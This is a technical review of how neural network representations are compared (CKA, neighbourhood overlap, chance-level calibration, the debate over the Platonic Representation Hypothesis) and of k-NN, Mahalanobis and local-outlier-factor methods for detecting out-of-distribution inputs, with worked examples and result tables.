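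The dominant images reflect a real property of the networks. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the networks plain images of the matching background colour, the activations were even larger. However, the property was not necessary for accuracy, since penalising a dominant direction during training removed the run of similar layers without making the classifier any worse.

A distant group like this should have very little effect on the neighbour lists of the other images. Neighbour scores are instead vulnerable to hubs near the centre, but a single hub fills only one place on each list. With the 30 neighbours used for ResNet152, it could change the overlap by at most about 0.03. Several hubs together can have a larger effect.

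### Coarse and fine agreement

CKA and neighbourhood overlap can show different patterns across the layers of the same network. Doimo and colleagues used both to compare each layer of ResNet152 with the output, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes. Linear CKA rose steadily from the early layers onwards, while neighbourhood overlap stayed low and then jumped near the output, as label overlap does.

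One explanation is that CKA and neighbourhood overlap respond to different levels of the class hierarchy. The middle layers already partly separate animals from objects, and this division remains at the output. It affects a very large number of pairs of inputs, so it raises CKA between these layers. Neighbourhood overlap rises only when the individual photographs closest to each input begin to match across the layers.

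They also computed CKA with a Gaussian kernel, which gives two inputs at distance *r* a similarity of

$$e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The width *σ* determines how quickly the similarity falls off. Doimo and colleagues set it to 0.2 times the average distance to the nearest neighbour, and the resulting curve resembled the one for neighbourhood overlap. Wider kernels made the late change more gradual.

CKA can therefore detect fine changes if the kernel is narrow enough. The difference is one of scale, and it does not show that neighbour lists are inherently better. With a kernel this narrow, however, a few unusually close pairs have most of the influence on the score. A pair at half the average nearest-neighbour distance has about 12,000 times the similarity of a pair at that average. Neighbourhood overlap, by contrast, gives every input's list equal weight.

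Finer comparisons also tend to need more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) computed CKA for many pairs of models on 500 random subsets of ImageNet. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images per subset. Gaussian CKA with a narrow kernel still varied slightly more with 30,000, because it depends more on which images are in the sample. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) cites doubts about CKA's reliability and proposes a version that uses an approximation of the data manifold.

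### Agreement expected by chance

Two unrelated representations can have a similarity score well above zero by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compares these chance levels for different scores.

For neighbourhood overlap, the calculation is short. Take one input and its *k* neighbours in the first representation. If the second representation is unrelated, its list is equally likely to be any set of *k* of the other *n* − 1 inputs, so each neighbour from the first list appears on it with probability *k*/(*n* − 1). The average overlap is therefore

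$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

The number of coordinates does not appear in this formula.

The numerator of linear CKA is proportional to the sum of the squared covariances between every coordinate of one representation and every coordinate of the other. Suppose each representation has *d* coordinates, and all 2*d* are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The true covariances between the representations are zero, but in a sample of *n* inputs, each squared covariance averages 1/(*n* − 1). Squares cannot cancel each other, so the *d*² terms add up to *d*²/(*n* − 1) on average.

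The denominator uses the covariances within each representation. The *d* variances contribute about *d*, and chance covariances and sampling error add about *d*(*d* + 1)/(*n* − 1). Dividing gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d+d(d+1)/(n-1)}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

When the width *d* is much smaller than the number of inputs *n*, two unrelated representations have a linear CKA of roughly *d*/*n*. With *d* = 1,000, *n* = 10,000 and *k* = 10 neighbours, their linear CKA is about 0.09 and their neighbourhood overlap is about 0.001.

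When *d* is much larger than *n*, CKA approaches 1 even for representations that have nothing in common. The inputs then have vectors of nearly equal length at nearly right angles to one another. The two tables match because, in both, the entries that pair an input with itself are large and the rest are small.

Width also inflates the score when the two representations really are related. Gröger and colleagues analyse two representations that share part of their signal. If the shared part accounts for half of the variance in each, the true CKA is 0.25. But for any fixed number of inputs, the measured value approaches 1 as width increases.

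Independent coordinates with equal variance are an unfavourable case for CKA. A more general version of the calculation replaces *d* with the participation ratio *D*. If a layer has 1,000 coordinates but *D* is 10, the chance level for 10,000 inputs is about 0.001, no higher than for neighbourhood overlap. Width still mattered in the real networks Gröger and colleagues tested. They used 1,024 images to estimate how high CKA could rise by chance between two image models from the same family, and this level had a correlation of 0.88 with the models' combined width.

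Some global scores avoid this problem. Representational similarity analysis ranks all the pairwise distances in each representation and correlates the two rankings. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, its chance level stayed close to zero at every width.

### Choosing the best layer pair

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. This raises the chance level further, because the highest of many random scores is usually well above their average. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Comparing two 32-layer models gives 1,024 layer pairs. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, which reduces the effect, but deeper models still have an advantage because they have more layer pairs.

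The same thing happens with neighbourhood overlap, but on a much smaller scale. With *k* = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.0098. Treating the lists as independent gives a standard deviation of about 0.001, so the best of 1,000 unrelated layer pairs would score about 0.013.

### Calibration by random re-pairing

Gröger and colleagues correct any similarity score by comparing it with the values it takes when the inputs of one representation are randomly re-paired.

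1. Compute the score for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the inputs in one representation, so that the vector for one photograph is compared with the vector for a random other item. Compute the score again, and repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order, and find the value 95% of the way up the list. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores. Call it *τ*.
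4. If the real score *s* is no higher than *τ*, set the calibrated score to 0. Otherwise, rescale it so that perfect agreement remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

For example, a CKA of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10 falls to 0.22, while an overlap of 0.20 with a threshold of 0.012 falls only to 0.19.

If a study reports the highest score over all layer pairs, the calibration must include that choice. Each shuffle must apply the same new order to every layer of one model. The researcher records the highest score from each shuffle and uses these maximum scores to set the threshold. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result does not work. In a test on random data, scores calculated this way still rose with the number of layers.

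Re-pairing does not remove agreement that comes from shared hubs, which are images that appear on many neighbour lists in both representations. It matches each hub with a different image, so this agreement is missing from the shuffled scores and remains in the calibrated score. Comparing each image's list with a different image's list, as described for ResNet152, would detect it.

The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. For inputs that come in groups, such as frames from the same video, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the grouping.

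### Whether larger models become more alike

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that models' representations become more alike as the models grow, even between image models and text models. Earlier support for it came from both CKA and neighbourhood overlap. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 image-text pairs, using 12 language models and 17 image models, which gives 204 model pairs. For each model pair, they took the highest score over all layer pairs.

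They then correlated each similarity score with the language models' ranking by capability. These correlations measure how consistently similarity rises with capability, not how similar the representations are.

| Score | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes (48 model pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
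| Neighbourhood overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbourhood overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in global similarity largely disappears, while the trend in shared neighbours remains. They found the same pattern with video models, although only the larger ones showed a clear rise in shared neighbours.

The result for neighbourhood overlap is strong because calibration barely changes it. The CKA result is harder to interpret, because its correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86 but not zero, and the 204 model pairs are far from independent, since they involve only 12 language models. All 204 pairs had a CKA significantly above chance, so the models share some global structure, but there is little evidence that they share more of it as they improve.

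Gröger and colleagues also tested whether different models place neighbours at similar distances, using Gaussian CKA with different kernel widths. With the narrowest kernel, calibrated scores were about zero, and for most model pairs they did not differ significantly from chance. They conclude that model representations converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

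This last conclusion is less certain. Before calibration, the scores with the narrowest kernel were close to 1 for all models, which suggests that the kernel gave almost every pair of different inputs a similarity near zero. That would leave very little information about distances to compare. Agreement did appear with the next kernel width, which was five times as large.

### What debiased CKA already corrects

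Debiased CKA is an established correction for the chance level of CKA. It leaves out the entries that pair each input with itself, which are the main reason wide, unrelated representations appear similar, and adjusts the remaining terms. Gröger and colleagues found that it closely matches their calibrated CKA for a single pair of representations. The argument from chance levels therefore applies mainly to studies that used uncorrected CKA.

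Debiasing does not correct for choosing the best layer pair. In the comparison of image and language models, debiased CKA had a correlation of 0.65 with capability, compared with 0.86 for ordinary linear CKA. Calibrating the highest score reduced the correlation to −0.01, so much of the trend that remained after debiasing may have come from the choice of layers.

Debiasing does not solve the problem of extreme inputs either. Nguyen and colleagues used a debiased form of CKA throughout, and a small group of images still dominated the score.

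### Global agreement without shared neighbours

Global similarity can also be strong when few neighbours match. Yashwante and Yu (2026), in *Time Series, Vision, and Language*, worked with sets of three items: a series of measurements, a plot of it and a written description. They represented each type of item with an existing model, trying 34 combinations of models, and trained small additional networks to place the members of each set close together in a common space.

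Averaged over several combinations, the cosine similarity between a series and its own plot was 0.72 higher than between mismatched items, but the neighbourhood overlap between series and plots was only 0.13. For series and descriptions, the figures were 0.57 and 0.08. Yashwante and Yu conclude that strong global similarity does not imply close agreement between neighbourhoods.

This is partly because training rewards the network for placing each series closer to its own plot than to other plots, but does not require the other series and plots to be in the same order around it. Small errors in position can therefore change most of an item's neighbours while leaving it closest to its match.

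However, 0.13 and 0.72 are not on the same scale. An overlap of 0.13 means about one neighbour in eight is the same, which would be far above chance if *k* were 10 and there were thousands of items. Gröger and colleagues make a similar point about CKA and neighbourhood overlap, so they compare how each score changes between models instead of comparing the scores with each other.

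## How neighbour scores depend on sample size, and what they leave out

Neighbourhood overlap resists some distortions that affect CKA, but the score depends on how many inputs the researcher samples. With *k* fixed, adding inputs brings the *k*-th neighbour closer, so two models' representations must match at a finer scale to keep the same score. In 2026, several groups disagreed about what this means for the claim that large models increasingly share neighbours.

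### One cluster at two sample sizes

Suppose one model spreads a cluster of inputs evenly over a square with sides of length 1. A second model puts each input in the same place, but shifted at random by about 0.02 along each axis. With 100 inputs, a circle around an input needs a radius of about 0.18 to hold ten neighbours. The shifts are small by comparison, so roughly nine of the ten neighbours stay the same. With 10,000 inputs, the radius is only about 0.018. The shifts are now about as large as the radius, and fewer than two of the ten neighbours stay the same.

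The overlap has fallen from about 0.9 to below 0.2, although the relation between the models is the same. Ten neighbours made up 10% of the smaller sample but only 0.1% of the larger one. Raising *k* to 1,000 restores both the radius of 0.18 and the high overlap. The ratio *k*/*n* therefore determines the size of the neighbourhoods being compared, so overlaps measured at very different ratios are not comparable.

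*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) gives the same warning about larger samples. It also reports that raising *k* from 10 to 50, with the number of cases fixed, had the opposite effect and increased overlap in every collection.

### Larger pools of images and captions

Much of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis comes from comparing nearest neighbours (*k* = 10) in a sample of 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia. Gröger and colleagues used the same data for their calibrated scores. Ten neighbours are about 1% of this sample, and some have little to do with the input because the sample contains nothing closer.

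In the April 2026 preprint *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues kept the 1,024 pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger pools. They compared the image model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbours per query | Overlap with 1,024 pairs | Overlap with 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The overlap stayed stable when *k* was kept at 1% of the pool. With *k* fixed at 10, an overlap of 0.008 is still more than 10,000 times the chance level for 15 million pairs. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so an overlap far above chance does not show convergence. They also found that most of the remaining matches in the larger pools were near-duplicates that their filter missed.

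Larger pools probably do not lower every overlap in this way. As the pool grew to a million pairs, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes kept an overlap of 0.59 to 0.62 at *k* = 1, and two DINOv2 models stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Choosing the best layers again for each pool did not change the pattern. Replacing the captions with descriptions of about 500 words raised the overlap between images and text, but the overlap still fell as the pool grew.

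In the small sample, stronger language models shared more neighbours with DINOv2. With a million pairs, this trend disappeared at *k* = 10 but returned when *k* was 1% of the pool. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. If so, the neighbour agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' calibration is not very local.

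Their second experiment, which used ImageNet classes, gives less consistent evidence about coarse structure. They correlated the rankings of pairwise distances in the two models and compared the result with the agreement between image models. Within classes, image-text agreement was 77–85% of the agreement between image models. Between class averages, image-text agreement was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 agreement between the two least similar image models. This comparison does not clearly show a larger gap for fine distinctions, so the evidence for one comes mainly from the larger pools.

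Overlap can also fall because one image has many valid captions. Koepke and colleagues used data with 11 captions per image or 12 images per caption and added the captions or images one at a time. A caption's nearest neighbours then became other captions of the same image, while the image's neighbours were still different images. Overlap fell even when *k* was 1% of the pool. Overlap stayed stable when they gave each query a fixed radius in each model and counted all captions of one image as a single item.

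### How much of the fall comes from scale

Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (preprint, October 2026) that the fall comes at least partly from the change of scale. They consider an input's *k* nearest neighbours in the first model and a circle of any radius around the same input in the second. The number of replaced neighbours always lies between the number of original neighbours outside the circle and the number of other inputs inside it. As the sample grows at a fixed *k*, the relevant circle shrinks, so smaller disagreements between the models are enough to move inputs across it.

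For image-language pairs, median overlap at *k* = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set of captioned photographs grew from 256 to 16,384. Overlap changed roughly as a power of the sample size, and the exponent depended on the models.

| Models compared | Median exponent | Overlap left after a tenfold increase in inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one language model with different random starts | −0.01 | 98% |
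| Two image models | −0.21 | 62% |
| An image model and a language model | −0.57 | 27% |
| Unrelated representations | −1.00 | 10% |

At the same *k*/*n*, medians for *k* = 100 were within 4% of those for *k* = 10, while those for *k* = 1 differed by up to 19%. Shi and colleagues then repeated the comparison between *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 using sentence encoders instead of language models. Overlap again changed little, as they had predicted beforehand. They had also planned to test the boundary-crossing law directly but did not, because none of their methods for estimating the necessary quantities passed a preliminary check.

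The two groups' results are compatible. The fall from 0.135 to 0.008 does not mean that the models became less alike, because the second number measures agreement at a much finer scale. But image-language overlap falls much faster than overlap between copies of one model, and scale alone cannot explain that gap, so image and language models do differ more in their close neighbours.

### Whether calibration removed a real trend

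Shi and colleagues also question the evidence that global similarity does not increase with model size. That evidence came from Gröger and colleagues, in a paper accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They found that the increase in CKA with model size largely disappeared once they calibrated the highest score over all layer pairs.

The chance level of linear CKA for one layer pair is

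$$\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1}$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the participation ratios of the two layers. The layers with the highest chance level need not be the ones with the highest real score. The calibration threshold, however, follows the largest chance level among all the layer pairs. If that level rises quickly with model size, calibration can remove or reverse a trend.

For example, suppose the highest CKA is 0.30 for a small model and 0.35 for a larger one, with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.15. The calibrated scores are then 0.26 and 0.24, so the small model now ranks higher. Such a reversal is much less likely with neighbourhood overlap, because its chance level is the same for every layer pair.

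Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models and correlated highest CKA with model size within each family.

| Family | Correlation with size before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The threshold followed the largest chance level in all four families. When the researchers compared fixed layers instead, either halfway through the models or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA did not change direction in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

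This is a fair conclusion, but the evidence for a global trend is also weak. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results each cover only three model sizes, too few for statistical significance. Shi and colleagues predicted that calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum would not reverse the LLaMA-1 trend, but it did, to −0.88. The problem is therefore not limited to calibrating a maximum.

Debiased CKA, which has an average chance level of zero, largely avoids the problem. Calibration changed the correlation between debiased CKA and model size by at most 0.06 in any family. Gröger and colleagues examined capability across all 12 language models instead of model size within each family, so the two groups' results may differ.

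Shi and colleagues also found that clipping extreme activations can reverse the relationship between neighbourhood overlap and model size. Studies of the Platonic hypothesis usually do this clipping before rescaling each vector to length one. Halfway through the BLOOMZ models, overlap above the chance level had a correlation with size of 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it. The correlation for CKA also reversed, from 0.70 with clipping to −1.00 without it.

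### Stronger and weaker kinds of agreement

Shi and colleagues rank the kinds of agreement by strength to explain the conflicting conclusions. One kind is stronger than another if any two models that agree exactly in the first sense must also agree in the second. The main sequence, from strongest to weakest, includes these five kinds.

| What the two models agree on | Score that depends on it |
|---|---|
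| All distances | Average difference between distances |
| All distances, apart from a common scale factor | Linear CKA |
| The order of all distances | Correlation between distance rankings |
| How each input ranks the others by distance | Information imbalance |
| Each input's *k* nearest neighbours | Neighbourhood overlap |

The Platonic hypothesis predicts agreement on all distances in an idealised case, but much of its evidence comes from neighbour lists, a weaker form of agreement near the bottom of the table. Two models can share every neighbour list and still differ on everything above it in the table. Exact agreement at one level implies agreement at the levels below, but partial agreement may not. For example, in the middle layers of ResNet152, CKA is high while neighbour overlap is low.

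Two models can have high overlap but low CKA if they rank all distances the same way and space them differently. The image and language models Shi and colleagues examined, however, must rank many distances differently. The researchers fitted a straight line between the squared distances in the two models, then allowed any curve that preserves order. In the typical pair, the curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the difference than the line did.

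### A global score made mostly of local links

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) argues that comparing neighbourhood overlap with CKA mixes two differences, because overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate the two, the paper proposes a global score that ignores distances.

You et al. score two models by the share of links that their minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of *n* − 1 links that connects all *n* inputs with the smallest total length. They tested the same 204 image-language model pairs as Gröger et al. After calibration, tree overlap generally rose with model size, and its rank correlation with neighbourhood overlap was 0.968. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

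Shi and colleagues object that a spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If such a link were missing, swapping it in for a longer one would shorten the tree. These links make up at least half of any tree, and on 136 model pairs they made up 84–85% of each tree and about 88% of the shared links. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats neighbourhood overlap at *k* = 1, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968.

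The remaining links join groups that nearest-neighbour links leave separate. In at least 93% of model pairs, more of these links matched than expected by chance, so the models share some structure beyond nearest neighbours. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size, as convergence requires. Even these links are often short, because the tree always uses the shortest available connection between two groups. Tree overlap is therefore weak evidence of convergence in overall layout.

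You and colleagues also tested how closely models agree on the distances between shared neighbours. After putting the distances in each model on a common scale, they gave each shared neighbour the weight

$$e^{-|\log(\text{distance in A}/\text{distance in B})|/\tau}$$

A smaller *τ* penalises differences more. Overlap kept 86% of its original value at *τ* = 1, 39% at 0.1 and 6% at 0.01. By a rough calculation, these figures fit an average difference of 15–20% between the two distances. The trend with model size also weakened as *τ* fell. The distances between shared neighbours therefore match only roughly across models, and even this rough match could arise partly because distances in high-dimensional data tend to be similar.

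### What a neighbour list leaves out

A neighbour list contains no distances, so it cannot show whether an input lies in a crowded or a sparse region. It also cannot show the arrangement of well-separated clusters unless *k* is large enough for lists to include inputs from other clusters. If each cluster has 100 inputs, *k* must be at least 100.

Neighbour lists can contain more geometric information when the data form one connected piece. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, for dense samples in a fixed low dimension, a k-NN graph determines the positions of the points up to rotation, reflection and overall scale, provided that *k* grows at a suitable rate with the sample size. Each point's list overlaps with its neighbours' lists, so together the lists constrain the whole shape. Shi and colleagues caution that learned representations usually vary in too many directions for this result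 to apply.

### Why neighbour lists are unstable

An input's list of *k* nearest neighbours changes whenever the *k*-th and (*k* + 1)-th neighbours swap places, and these are often almost equally far away. If density is constant around the input, the logarithm of the ratio between their distances averages 1/(*kd*) in *d* dimensions. With *k* = 10 and *d* = 10, the 11th neighbour is on average about 1% farther away than the 10th. The list is certain to stay the same if the difference between the two distances is more than twice the largest change in any distance from the input. This difference shrinks as the sample grows, so the guarantee covers fewer inputs.

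Exact ties can create false agreement between models. Suppose 1,000 texts end in the same token and, within each of two models, have identical last-token representations before the first layer. Breaking ties by position in the data file gives each text almost the same ten neighbours in both models, so the overlap is close to 1. Breaking ties at random gives an overlap of about 0.01. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) is one of several studies that break ties by position, which is harmless only when ties are rare.

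If a hub, such as one of the plain pictures in ResNet152, moves slightly, it can enter or leave thousands of neighbour lists at once. Errors for different inputs are therefore not independent, and a margin of error that assumes independence will be too narrow.

In high dimensions, the distances from one point to all the others become nearly equal. This effect, called distance concentration, makes near-ties more common. For points with 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates, these distances vary by only about 2% around their average, and the nearest of 10,000 points is less than 10% closer than a typical one. Small amounts of noise can then change most of the points in a neighbour list. The problem is smaller for real representations, which usually vary in far fewer independent directions than they have coordinates.

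Gröger and colleagues say that distance concentration inflates overlap between random representations, but their formula for the chance level, *k*/(*n* − 1), does not support this because it does not depend on dimension. The greater risk is that two related representations will appear unrelated.

### What a study should report

A reader needs the following details to interpret a neighbour score.

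| Detail | What to state |
|---|---|
| Scale | *k*, *n* and *k*/*n*, with results for several values of *k* |
| Inputs | Where neighbours come from, and how the study removed duplicates |
| Distance | Euclidean or cosine, and any clipping, centring or rescaling |
| Ties | Whether the study broke them at random or by position |
| Layers | Which layers it compared, and whether it chose them by their scores |
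| Chance level | *k*/(*n* − 1) for one layer pair, or shuffled maximum scores if it chose the best pair |

A researcher comparing a new sample of 10,000 inputs with earlier results at *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024 should use a *k* of about 98. If the sample grows during the study, keeping the same queries prevents a change in scale from being confused with a change in the inputs.

Repeating the analysis at several values of *k* takes little extra computation. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) uses overlap before training to predict how well two models will work together afterwards. It repeats the analysis at *k* = 20, 50 and 100 and reaches the same conclusions as at *k* = 10. This supports the prediction at those scales but does not test finer agreement, which would require a smaller *k* or more inputs.

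Comparing two models known to be similar, such as copies trained from different random starts, also helps to interpret a score. An overlap of 0.1 between an image model and a language model suggests much less similarity if two such copies score 0.9 on the same inputs than if they score only 0.2.

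## Flagging inputs that lie far from the training examples

If a network places similar inputs close together, an input unlike the training data may end up far from every training example. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) built a detector on this idea in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. It uses a single layer and leaves the network unchanged. They call their paper the first study of k-NN distance for out-of-distribution detection, although Bahri and colleagues had earlier proposed a detector that uses neighbours at several layers.

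### The k-NN detector

The detector works on the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.

1. Run the training set through the network and store the penultimate-layer vector of each input.
2. Divide every vector by its length, so that all of them have length one. These vectors form the reference set.
3. Scale a new input's vector in the same way and find the distance to its *k*-th nearest member of the reference set.
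4. Flag the input if this distance is above a threshold, chosen so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

Setting the threshold requires no OOD examples. Sun and colleagues chose *k* separately, from ten values between 1 and 5,000, and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and 1,000 for ImageNet. Averaging the distances to all *k* neighbours worked about as well as using only the distance to the *k*-th.

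Suppose a layer has only two coordinates, the reference set has four members and *k* = 2.

| Input | Vector | Length | Scaled vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | (10, 0) | 10 | (1, 0) |
| Reference 2 | (12, 5) | 13 | (0.92, 0.38) |
| Reference 3 | (8, 6) | 10 | (0.80, 0.60) |
| Reference 4 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.60, 0.80) |
| New input A | (30, 16) | 34 | (0.88, 0.47) |
| New input B | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 1) |

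After scaling, the two nearest reference inputs to A are at distances 0.10 and 0.15, so A's score is 0.15. The two nearest to B are at 0.63 and 0.89, so B's score is 0.89. The four reference inputs, each left out of its own neighbour list, have scores of 0.63, 0.39, 0.28 and 0.53. With so few reference inputs, the threshold must accept all four, so it is 0.63. The detector accepts A and flags B.

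A threshold based on the reference inputs can be too strict, because a network may place its training inputs closer together than new inputs of the same kind. The error can be small, though. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) applied the detector to radar images in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, using a threshold meant to flag 1% of in-distribution inputs. The detector flagged 1.0% to 1.7% of new images of the same kind, depending on the network and *k*.

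### Why the vectors need scaling

Without scaling, the familiar input, A, wrongly looks more unusual than B, because its second-nearest reference input is 24.2 away and B's is only 8.9 away.

Sun and colleagues found the same problem in an ImageNet classifier. In-distribution inputs tended to have longer vectors, and long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions. Scaling the vectors to the same length lowered the average share of OOD inputs that the detector accepted (FPR95) from about 99% to 38%.

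A vector's length does not always reflect how familiar the input is. *MOOD* (2026) compared 17 detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials, and found that vector length alone separated in-distribution from OOD inputs no better than chance, with a mean AUROC of 0.500.

*Catalyst* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, describes its k-NN baseline as the average distance between unscaled vectors. If its experiments followed that description, they may understate how well k-NN works, because k-NN depends heavily on scaling.

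### Mahalanobis distance

The main older alternative describes each class by its average instead of storing every example. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, score an input with vector *z* by

$$s(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average vector of class *c*. The covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, describes how much the vectors vary around their class averages in each direction. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class.

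If the coordinates vary independently, the formula divides each squared difference by that coordinate's variance. Suppose the variances are 4 and 0.25 and the class average is at (0, 0). An input at (2, 0) scores 4/4 = 1, while an input at (0, 2) scores 4/0.25 = 16. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second differs from it in a direction in which the class varies much less. The k-NN detector, by contrast, gives all directions equal weight.

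The Mahalanobis score ranks inputs by density if every class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. Lee and colleagues note that under this assumption, class probabilities have exactly the form computed by an ordinary classifier's output layer. But a network can have such an output layer without having Gaussian classes. Sun and colleagues tested the vectors of each class and rejected the Gaussian assumption at the 5% level. With thousands of inputs per class, a test can detect even slight departures from a Gaussian, so the result does not show how much the assumption hurts out-of-distribution detection.

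Mahalanobis distance would clearly fail if the members of a class formed a ring. The class average would lie in the empty centre, so an input there would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no training example was nearby. Its k-NN distance would correctly be large.

Lee and colleagues also made two additions to the method. The first changes each pixel slightly to bring the input closer to its nearest class, then measures the distance again. This tends to separate in-distribution from OOD inputs more clearly. The second combines scores from several layers. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers (SVHN) as the OOD data, FPR95 was 45.5% with the distance alone, 7.7% with the pixel change and 3.6% with both additions. Two papers that report results for Mahalanobis distance may therefore have tested quite different detectors.

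### Local outlier factor

Classes can differ in how tightly their members cluster, so the same k-NN distance may be normal in one class and unusual in another. Local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours.

For an input *x* and a neighbour *o*, LOF first computes a reachability distance, which is the larger of the distance between them and *o*'s own *k*-th neighbour distance:

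$$\text{reach}(x,o)=\max\{\,r_k(o),\;d(x,o)\,\}$$

The local density of *x* is 1 divided by its average reachability distance to its *k* neighbours. The local outlier factor (LOF) is the average local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of *x*. A value near 1 means that *x* has about the same local density as its neighbours, and a much larger value marks an outlier.

Suppose one group of reference inputs lies at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a line and another at 10, 12, 14 and 16. With *k* = 2, a new input at 1.3 has a k-NN distance of 1.1 and one at 13 has a k-NN distance of 1.0, so the two look almost equally unusual by this measure. Their LOF values differ much more, at 7.0 and 0.67, because the first input is far outside a tight group while the second is in the middle of a loose one.

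LOF nevertheless did much worse than k-NN distance when Sun and colleagues compared them on one CIFAR-10 network. LOF had an average FPR95 of 40.1% and an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 11.1% and 0.979 for k-NN distance. They did not investigate why. One possible reason is that some OOD inputs have isolated training examples as their nearest neighbours. The input and its neighbours are then both in sparse regions, so LOF stays close to 1.

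### The results in 2022

Sun and colleagues compared the detectors on five collections of OOD images, using a network trained on CIFAR-10 as an ordinary classifier. The table gives FPR95, so lower is better.

| OOD images | k-NN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.0% | 9.2% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 18.5% | 67.7% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Textures | 26.7% | 23.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 47.8% | 83.5% |
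| Average | 29.15% | 37.94% |

Mahalanobis distance did better than k-NN on three of the five collections, but it did so badly on LSUN and Places365 that k-NN had the better average. An operator who does not know what kind of OOD input to expect might reasonably prefer k-NN for its more even results.

Both methods improved with supervised contrastive training, in which a network learns to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. The average FPR95 on the same five collections fell to 11.07% for k-NN and 16.52% for SSD+, a detector that combines contrastive training with Mahalanobis distance. SSD+ was still slightly better on SVHN, at 1.5% against 2.4% for k-NN.

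The gap was larger on ImageNet. With contrastive training, k-NN averaged an FPR95 of 38.47% across four OOD datasets, compared with 63.24% for SSD+. Sun and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet's many classes and greater complexity, which make the Gaussian assumption less realistic.

With ordinary training on ImageNet, k-NN had no clear advantage over the energy score, which needs no reference set. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the network's class scores, so it is low when no class fits well.

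| OOD images | FPR95, k-NN | FPR95, energy score |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| SUN (scenes) | 68.9% | 59.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 78.2% | 64.9% |
| Textures | 10.9% | 53.7% |

k-NN had a lower average FPR95 than the energy score only because of its result on Textures. The energy score was better on the other three collections and had a higher average AUROC (0.862 against 0.844). The strong ImageNet results for k-NN therefore depend on how the network was trained as well as on the detector.

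### A smaller reference set

*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) lists memory use as a limitation of k-NN methods and reports that they noticeably slow down small, fast networks. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and the classifier used by Sun and colleagues represents each as a vector of 2,048 numbers. At four bytes per number, these vectors take up about 10.5 gigabytes. The class averages and covariance matrix for Mahalanobis distance take up only about 25 megabytes.

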